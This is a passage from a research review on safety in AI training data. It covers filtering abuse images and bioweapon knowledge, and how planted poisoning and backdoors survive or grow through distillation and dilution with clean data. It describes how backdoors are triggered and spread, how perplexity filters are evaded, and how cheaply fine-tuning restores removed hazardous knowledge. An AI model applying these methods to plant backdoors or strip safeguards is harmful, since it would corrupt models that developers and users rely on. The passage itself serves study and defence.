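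This is better evidence about filters than about models' ability to combine concepts. The detector may have missed some pictures of children with glasses, in which case the model didn't have to combine the two. Creţu and colleagues rely on earlier research to show that models can combine concepts. They also cite a model that could not generate people after its developers removed all images of people from the training data. That shows that thorough filtering can work, but few developers would accept a model with that limitation.

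These models can probably generate abuse images mainly because they can combine what they learn from pictures of children and from adult sexual content, and the abuse images in their training data matter most for reproducing the likenesses of particular victims. Removing the illegal images is still necessary, both legally and for those victims, but models would still be able to combine the other material. Thorn and other groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

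### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can require companies to delete trained models as well as datasets. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done so for models built on wrongly obtained data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. 404 Media counted five such cases by December 2023. In one, Amazon settled over children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. In another, the maker of a weight-loss app for children settled charges that it had not properly verified parental consent. Both cases were brought under a US children's online privacy law.

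Such an order goes further than data deletion because the company has to give up the model too. But neither case concerned abuse images, and an order against one company does not bind people who have already downloaded its model. It works best when a single company holds the only copy, as with Alexa, but many people had copies of Stable Diffusion.

### Amazon's million reports

Developers now check more of their data before training. In 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for its models and removed them before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Google and OpenAI have also found and reported such material. Meta and Anthropic also scan for it, and Anthropic said it had none to report.

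US companies send these reports to NCMEC. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of training data. Not all of these reports involve abuse images, because Amazon set its matching loosely to avoid missing any, and it acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives".

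The reports also did not concern AI-made images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains the confusion in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for AI-made images and for real images in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-made images, and a press release for a US Senate bill repeated the mistake.

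Figures for the other companies are also uncertain. In January 2026 an NCMEC official said they had collectively made "a handful of reports" about training data. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave the number as more than 12,000, not counting Amazon's.

Amazon's scan protected its own models but did little to get the images taken offline. Its reports didn't include where the images came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or have them removed, and other companies' crawlers could still collect them. Amazon said it didn't have this information because of how it had obtained the data. NCMEC has since noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026.

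Websites could stop some of this material before crawlers reach it. Thiel found that part of it came from mainstream platforms, which usually check images when users upload them and may never have checked older posts. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes new British rules that will require large platforms to look for known abuse images and, in public posts only, for ones that nobody has catalogued. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

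### Testing without breaking the law

Checking a dataset doesn't reveal what a model trained on it can do. The obvious test is to ask the model for an illegal image, but if it produces one, the tester has committed a crime. This kept developers in Britain from testing their own safeguards, according to *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), a notice from the Christian charity CARE.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, provides a way around this by allowing a government minister to let chosen organisations possess image generators capable of making abuse images, for purposes such as testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) had proposed that the defence also cover extreme pornography and intimate images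 shared without consent. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF.

Researchers elsewhere need methods that produce no images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes assessing, without generating harmful content, whether someone has specialised a model to produce it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) looks for such specialisation in the weights of LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a narrower subject.

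## Removing biological threat knowledge from training data

A hash list can identify a known abuse image, but no comparable tool exists for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, because people can word the same fact in many ways. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge out of a model has to filter by subject, and therefore decide which parts of biology are too dangerous to teach.

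*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public tests of this approach. The team, mainly from EleutherAI (a research nonprofit) and the UK AI Security Institute, was most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Teaching such a model to refuse dangerous questions gives little protection, because a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo it.

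### The Deep Ignorance filters

The team started with 24,453 documents from WMDP, a public project that measures hazardous knowledge through related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves. A language model extracted key terms from these documents. The first filter kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed.

A keyword list can't distinguish a laboratory manual from a notice telling people to cover their coughs, since both may mention pathogens. So the team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to select which of the documents flagged by the keyword list to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

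They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a "strong" filter deleted everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but kept flagged midtraining documents that the classifier cleared, so it deleted only 5.0% of the midtraining documents. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

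### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's biology test has four answers per question, and always choosing the longest one gives a score of 46%. The team had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so the ordinary test could hardly separate knowledge from good guessing. They made two stricter versions. One left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without showing the options together.

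The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly further. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering caused no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, school and college biology, common sense and reading. However, the models are small by current standards, and the tests cover facts, not the practical skill of planning or carrying out laboratory work.

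The team also tried replacing hazardous knowledge with falsehoods. They had a model rewrite the WMDP documents with incorrect biology and added the rewritten documents to the midtraining data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test. The team suspects that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### How much retraining the filter withstood

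Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores. Filtering therefore lowers the risk that companies will accidentally remove a safeguard when they adapt open models to their own documents.

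Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a 10,000-step run costs only about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce and a collection of truly dangerous text would need even more expertise. That is plausible, but they did not test how good an attacker's data would have to be.

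Data is much less of an obstacle for specialised biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences that are mostly public. Developers of these models already filter training data by subject. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins.

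Maiwald and colleagues measured how well filtering works by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle to restoring performance in much larger models.

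They also found that fine-tuning the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of the ability. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one test of viral mutations and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained between the two models.

The evidence is weaker for Evo 2 itself. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Black and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model on the excluded viruses improved some potentially dangerous abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is unclear how much the filter had reduced those abilities. Scores on tests of these abilities also do not translate directly into a risk of harm.

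### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool finds it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts, meant to be hard for non-experts to answer without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

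Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks, but none resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied documents.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the same page without the model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring if a more capable model could combine many papers or explain them to a beginner. Questions that can be answered from one abstract don't measure those abilities.

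The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train a filtered model and give only approved researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

### Why facts are easier to remove than behaviour

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and against willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects, one of them by Maini and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the models from Maini's team and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning. (A later section describes filters that failed to remove traits from Google's Gemini.)

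They suggest that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in relatively few documents. But being rude or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Examples of toxic writing may even help a model recognise what it should avoid.

Other experiments support the claim about facts. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some virus families, one of their mid-sized models got worse mainly at those families. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of general language models, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep the rest of biology. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered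 model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

That result came from deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried hiding individual medical words and phrases while keeping the text around them. The largest model trained this way did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this method also reduced knowledge of biology less than deleting documents did.

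They then tested whether a model has to know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not become noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

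Rathi and Radford think the first model succeeded because it could tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This distinction does not help with toxic text, which mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. In a further test that fits this explanation, the filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar.

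So the explanation in *Deep Ignorance* is probably right about facts but incomplete about refusals, which also depend on how the developer filters. Another problem with the comparison to toxicity is that the biology tests measure whether a model can answer correctly, while the attacks on toxicity filters measure whether it will misbehave. A model that has never learned any virology fails the biology test even if it complies with every request. To separate these effects, researchers would have to filter both biological threat text and toxic text out of one dataset and measure knowledge and willingness in the same model.

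### Where hazardous biology begins

A filter has to separate dangerous biological knowledge from the rest, but there is no clear boundary between them. Vaccine researchers and people trying to cause an outbreak would use much of the same vocabulary and concepts, and would reason about the same causes and effects, such as how a virus spreads and how the body fights it.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured this overlap inside a 14-billion-parameter model. They recorded the model's internal activity for hazardous questions from WMDP and for ordinary virology questions, then plotted both on a two-dimensional map. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the ordinary ones. After conventional refusal training, the model refused 97 of the 166 ordinary virology questions.

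The rarity of hazardous text makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly removes 5% of benign ones. In a collection of a million documents, 1,000 are hazardous and 999,000 are benign:

hazardous documents removed: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

benign documents removed: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

benign share of everything removed: 49,950 / 50,900 ≈ 98%

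The filter also leaves 50 hazardous documents in the data. For even half of the documents it removes to be hazardous, it would have to remove no more than about 1 in 1,000 benign documents.

A second filter reduces the number of benign documents removed, which is why *Deep Ignorance* uses two steps. If a second filter with the same error rates checked everything the first one flagged, and their errors were independent, the two would remove only about 2,500 benign documents but miss about 98 hazardous ones instead of 50. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both filters are likely to misclassify the same virology papers.

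*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents and that 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The 44% is much better than the 2% in the example, but it depends on how common hazardous documents were in the test set. The paper also attributes the loss of over 8% of the training data to this classifier, whereas O'Brien and colleagues attribute that loss to the keyword list used alone.

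A developer that loses 5% or 8% of a huge dataset can usually find other text to replace it. The bigger problem is that the wrongly removed documents come mostly from the sciences closest to the hazard. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic built filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), they found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

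Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best on their test documents. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard test than one trained without filtering. The test documents were synthetic, and the researchers suspect that they differed too much from real web pages.

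The smaller classifier worked better alone. At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering lowered accuracy on the hazard test from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which is 25% on this test. The effect is real, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse the effect.

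Other companies filter too, but publish less about it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Outsiders can't judge whether a company's filter had much effect without knowing what it removed and how the company tested the result.

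### Keeping or confining the knowledge

Filtering also denies the knowledge to people with good reasons to use it. Several newer methods instead train the model on hazardous text and try to control what happens afterwards.

| Approach | What the developer does | Where the knowledge ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Removable weights | Directs learning about one subject into one part of the model, which can be deleted | Mostly in the removable part |
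| Token inoculation | Marks hazardous sentences and trains the model to refuse when the mark is absent | Throughout the model |
| Unlearning | Changes a finished model to suppress the subject | Often still in the model |

Shilov and colleagues tested removable weights on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved some of its weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only those weights, which the team set to zero after training. The method made general learning about 6% less efficient.

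Restoring the lost knowledge then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same number as for a model trained with strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each subject. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only half the time. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each version.

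With a module switched off, GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters performed much like models trained on filtered data. GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as unknown. The filtered model then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through its training, while GRAM predicted them as well as one that was 60% of the way through.

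This is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. That would help with the 50 hazardous documents the filter missed in the example above. The method may also suit open-weight models, since a developer could delete the dangerous modules before release.

The evidence on tampering is more limited than for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with only about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They also did not test whether later training as an assistant would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says the company had not used GRAM in any production model and might never do so. It also says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general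 knowledge for any method to separate.

Lee and colleagues propose token inoculation, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during extra pretraining. Fine-tuning then uses each hazardous question twice, teaching the model to answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company never gives users the marker, and typing it into a question did not get the model to answer.

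On the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. The average score on biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training alone pushed hazardous accuracy down to 1.9% but also cut the average on the other questions to 47.9%. When the model had to write its own answers, the inoculated version refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions, none of which the original model had refused.

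Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous answers in fine-tuning were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). This complicates the division between facts and behaviour in *Deep Ignorance*, because removing facts makes a model less able to help an attacker but may also make it worse at deciding which questions to refuse. Token inoculation leaves all the knowledge in the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps those weights private, so the method is unsuitable for open models.

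Unlearning is meant for models that have already learned the hazardous material. Its usual side effect is damage to nearby science, which Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent with geometry. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ronchetti gives the model harmless questions from the same field and finds the main directions in which those points lie. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions, then

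P = I − VVᵀ

removes any component along them (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing). Every change to the selected weights passes through P first. For a harmless question whose point h lies entirely along the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the change has no effect. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning.

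Ronchetti tested this on cybersecurity rather than biology. After the treatment, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 1.5% of hazardous requests, down from 17.9%, and still complied with all the harmless ones. Yet its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous facts fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B's score on those questions fell by about 10 points, but its general knowledge score fell by 20. A third model had almost never refused requests before the treatment and still didn't afterwards.

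Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and leaves most of the facts in place. Qwen's hazard score did not recover during 100 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, but it had dropped by only about one point, so there was little to recover.

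## Whether planted content survives into the next model's training data

Many developers train models on text that another model wrote, so a false claim planted in that model's training data could reach the new model without anyone planting it again. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that content planted with ordinary poisoning methods mostly doesn't spread this way.

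The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on instruction data that contained 2% poison. Some of the poison taught a claim or an opinion, for example that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.718) or that OpenAI is the best technology company. The rest planted backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, reply negatively or refuse to help when a trigger appeared. They then gave the poisoned models ordinary questions from the same public datasets and collected the answers as training data for the next model.

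The infection rate is the share of those answers that contain the payload. It stayed below 0.1% when the team varied the amount of poison, but some rates in their fuller results were higher. The false value of e appeared in 1.10% of one model's answers, and one type of backdoor reached 0.45%. The false-value attack succeeded 84% of the time on the poisoned model itself, so 1.10% is still a steep drop.

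Some of the near-zero rates are weak evidence. The planted recommendation for OpenAI worked in at most 5.3% of tests on the first model, so there was almost nothing to pass on. The backdoors are a better test because most of them worked more than 85% of the time when the trigger was present, yet none appeared in more than 0.45% of the answers.

### Questions that miss the subject

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the questions developers ask. A poisoned model usually produces the payload only when a question concerns a particular subject or includes the trigger, and developers rarely ask such questions by chance. The team checked 4.3 million questions in three public datasets and found that between 0.00% and 0.24% of them touched on the poisoned subject, depending on the dataset and the payload.

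For the same reason, poisoning more of the first model's data doesn't help the attacker. The model gives the planted answer more reliably, but the attacker doesn't choose what the next developer asks it. Liang and colleagues argue that even poisoning 40% of the data would not change this.

The highest of those shares gives a rough upper limit. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 answers, 0.24% of the questions touch the subject, and the model responds with the payload every time:

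0.0024 × 100,000 = 240

At most 240 training examples would then carry the payload. This assumes that the payload never appears in the model's other answers, but the 1.10% result shows that it sometimes does. At that rate, 100,000 answers would contain 1,100 copies. A wrong value for a constant can probably appear in many calculations even when the question doesn't mention the constant.

### Whether 240 examples are enough

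Although 240 is close to the 250 planted documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, the similarity is weak evidence that a 0.24% share of synthetic answers can do harm. The backdoor documents were long and were used in pretraining. Developers often use synthetic answers in fine-tuning, where the examples may be much shorter and the payload may be an opinion.

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents use their tools in hidden ways, fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B 161 times with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. Runs with fewer than 750 never produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. By contrast, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 100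 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative.

Depending on what they teach, 240 examples could be far too few or more than enough. A developer who doesn't know what the planted examples teach therefore can't treat a low infection rate as proof of safety.

### When the questions do reach the subject

Planted content passes from teacher to student much more easily if the developer's questions cover the poisoned subject. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) put 25 poisoned examples into a teacher's instruction data, 0.25% of the total. The examples concerned a task that the student would also learn from the teacher. In one case the task was summarising product reviews, and the planted content was an advertisement for one shop. On the targeted task, the student gave biased answers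 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the teacher, so the bias grew slightly in the student.

In another version, the attacker targeted as many tasks as possible. On tasks not used in the distillation, biased answers were roughly 6 to 29 times as common in the student model as in the teacher.

These results are compatible with the low infection rates because the studies made different assumptions about the attacker. Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a small sample, perhaps 50, of the questions the student's developer would use. Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker planted content on a fixed subject and had no influence over the questions. Many developers take their questions from the same public datasets, so an attacker could often make a good guess. When a model rewrites web pages, no question has to touch on the planted subject, because the claim is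 already in the text. This is why most planted opinions survived the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues.

The evidence is more mixed for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the teachers had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When 0.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger, the students inherited the backdoor, with success rates of 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models. At 2%, one student reached 89.2%, while three methods that trained on fixed answers from the teacher reached 53% to 62%.

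*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found almost no backdoor transfer at a poisoning ratio of 1%. On average, its student models complied with at most 2.4% of harmful requests containing the trigger, down from 16–33% before distillation. One possible reason this differs from Fu and colleagues' result is that they used mostly general instructions, while most of the training in this safety distillation pushed the student towards refusing. A direct test would use the same backdoored teacher for both kinds of distillation.

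### A payload that spreads, and a filter against it

Liang and colleagues also built a payload that does spread through unrelated questions. In most of their backdoor tests, it appeared in more than half of the synthetic answers. When they trained five generations of models, each on answers from the one before, the payload's success rate held steady or rose, while ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first generation.

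It weakened several backdoors, which had worked nearly every time on the first model but now worked only about half the time. In their conference slides, Liang and colleagues describe an apparent trade-off between poisoning a model and infecting the next one. The infection rate also counts answers that contradict the payload, such as one that gave e as 3.14 and immediately added that this is actually the value of pi.

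The team tested a defence that filters text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. Perplexity tends to jump when a planted sentence appears in an unrelated answer. The filter caught 87.2% of payloads inserted at random places and wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. It caught only 29.2% of payloads when they were better disguised.

Half of the examples in that test contained poison, which makes the filter look more useful than it would be in practice. In a set of 5,000 examples with 2% poison, there would be 100 poisoned and 4,900 clean ones:

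poisoned examples removed: 0.292 × 100 ≈ 29

clean examples removed: 0.136 × 4,900 ≈ 666

The developer would throw away about 23 clean examples for each poisoned one and still keep 71 of the poisoned ones. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that perplexity filters, bias detectors and language models acting as judges were inadequate against their planted biases. However, a payload that appears in half of all answers should be fairly easy to notice by searching for similar sentences in answers about unrelated topics.

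### When clean data makes the poison stronger

A developer who adds clean data to dilute suspected poisoned examples can make the poisoning worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

One experiment used 600 poisoned examples in which a user called Michael asked for a kind of bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names asked the same thing and got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% and stayed low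 for everyone else. The model that judged the answers was lenient, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this doesn't explain the difference between names.

The team found the same pattern in three other experiments:

| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour | Rate with trigger, poison only | Rate with trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird names | Talking like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
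| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Cheating on graded tasks | Harmful answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Reading marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three experiments used Qwen3-8B and the last used a small image classifier. In the second, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers, none containing a German word. (A later section covers how a trait can pass through such text.) The clean data was 100,000 similar lists written without that instruction. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4%, so neither longer training nor a larger dataset explains the 72%.

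The cheating experiment had the smallest effect but is the closest to real safety work. Its poisoned examples included an instruction to cheat. Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, so that a model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. When clean examples were mixed in, the model gave more harmful answers with the cheating instruction but not with a normal one. A safety test of a model trained only on the cheating examples would have found very little, because the model already gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time before this training.

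### Why contrast matters

In the poisoned bird examples, the old names always appear with both a question about birds and the name Michael, so training can link the 19th-century style to either one. Clarke and colleagues think training mostly links it to the question, which makes up much more of the example than a single name. The style then rarely appears in conversations about other things. The clean examples contain the same kind of question without the style, so the name becomes the better explanation for it.

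They express this in a simple regression model. On ordinary prompts that contain the trigger, the student shows a fraction L of the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples:

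no clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 clean examples of the same task: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The second figure is close to the 72% in the German experiment, but the team chose the constants only as an illustration, so the match doesn't confirm the model. The model also can't explain why enough poisoned data works without any clean data. Google's Gemma 3 4B began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

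### When dilution still works

The effect depends on the clean data resembling the poison. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half the lists reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. But in the cheating experiment, general instructions alone still raised the rate of harmful answers somewhat, to 9.7%.

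The attack also needs enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced German in 18% of answers to Michael, and 400 produced none. The 240 examples from the earlier calculation would therefore have failed in this experiment. Near that threshold, heavy dilution did weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean ones from 50,000 to 200,000 cut the highest rate of German answers from 16% to at most 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate stayed above 40% even with 400,000 clean ones.

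Clarke and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which clean data weakened the poison. In one, a hidden preference nearly disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without that preference. The poison in that study already worked on its own, so there was an effect for the clean data to weaken.

Training on clean data afterwards, instead of mixing it in, does not reliably remove planted behavior either. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), agents kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean fine-tuning even made the planted command appear more often.

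Synthetic datasets may be especially prone to the dilution effect because they often contain thousands of answers in the same format. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a developer who distils several specialised models (the teachers) into one (the student). If the teacher that writes the legal answers has an unwanted trait, legal questions could act as the trigger and the other teachers' answers as the clean contrast. Each teacher's data might look harmless when tested separately, so the developer would need to test the student trained on the full mixture, with prompts from every subject. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an answer, but they have not tested this. Their language experiments used two small models and no pretraining, so it is unknown how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

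## How a word habit spread through OpenAI's models

In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was increasingly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors. Nobody had introduced the habit on purpose. The company traced its growth to a reward meant to make one optional ChatGPT personality more playful, then found the same words in the training data of a later model that never offered that personality. Because the habit was harmless, OpenAI could describe its spread through a commercial system in unusual detail in *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

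### From a complaint to a cause

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases confirmed the researcher's observation but did not explain the cause, and OpenAI did not find them especially alarming.

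A few months later, the words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Each has its own system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The one for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how over-represented the word was:

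Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have affected all personalities more evenly. But some of the difference may come from the prompt, which asked for playful language, rather than from training. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

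The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Since the compared outputs came from the same task, a difference in subject can't explain this. However, the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the playful style and made the word more common as a side effect.

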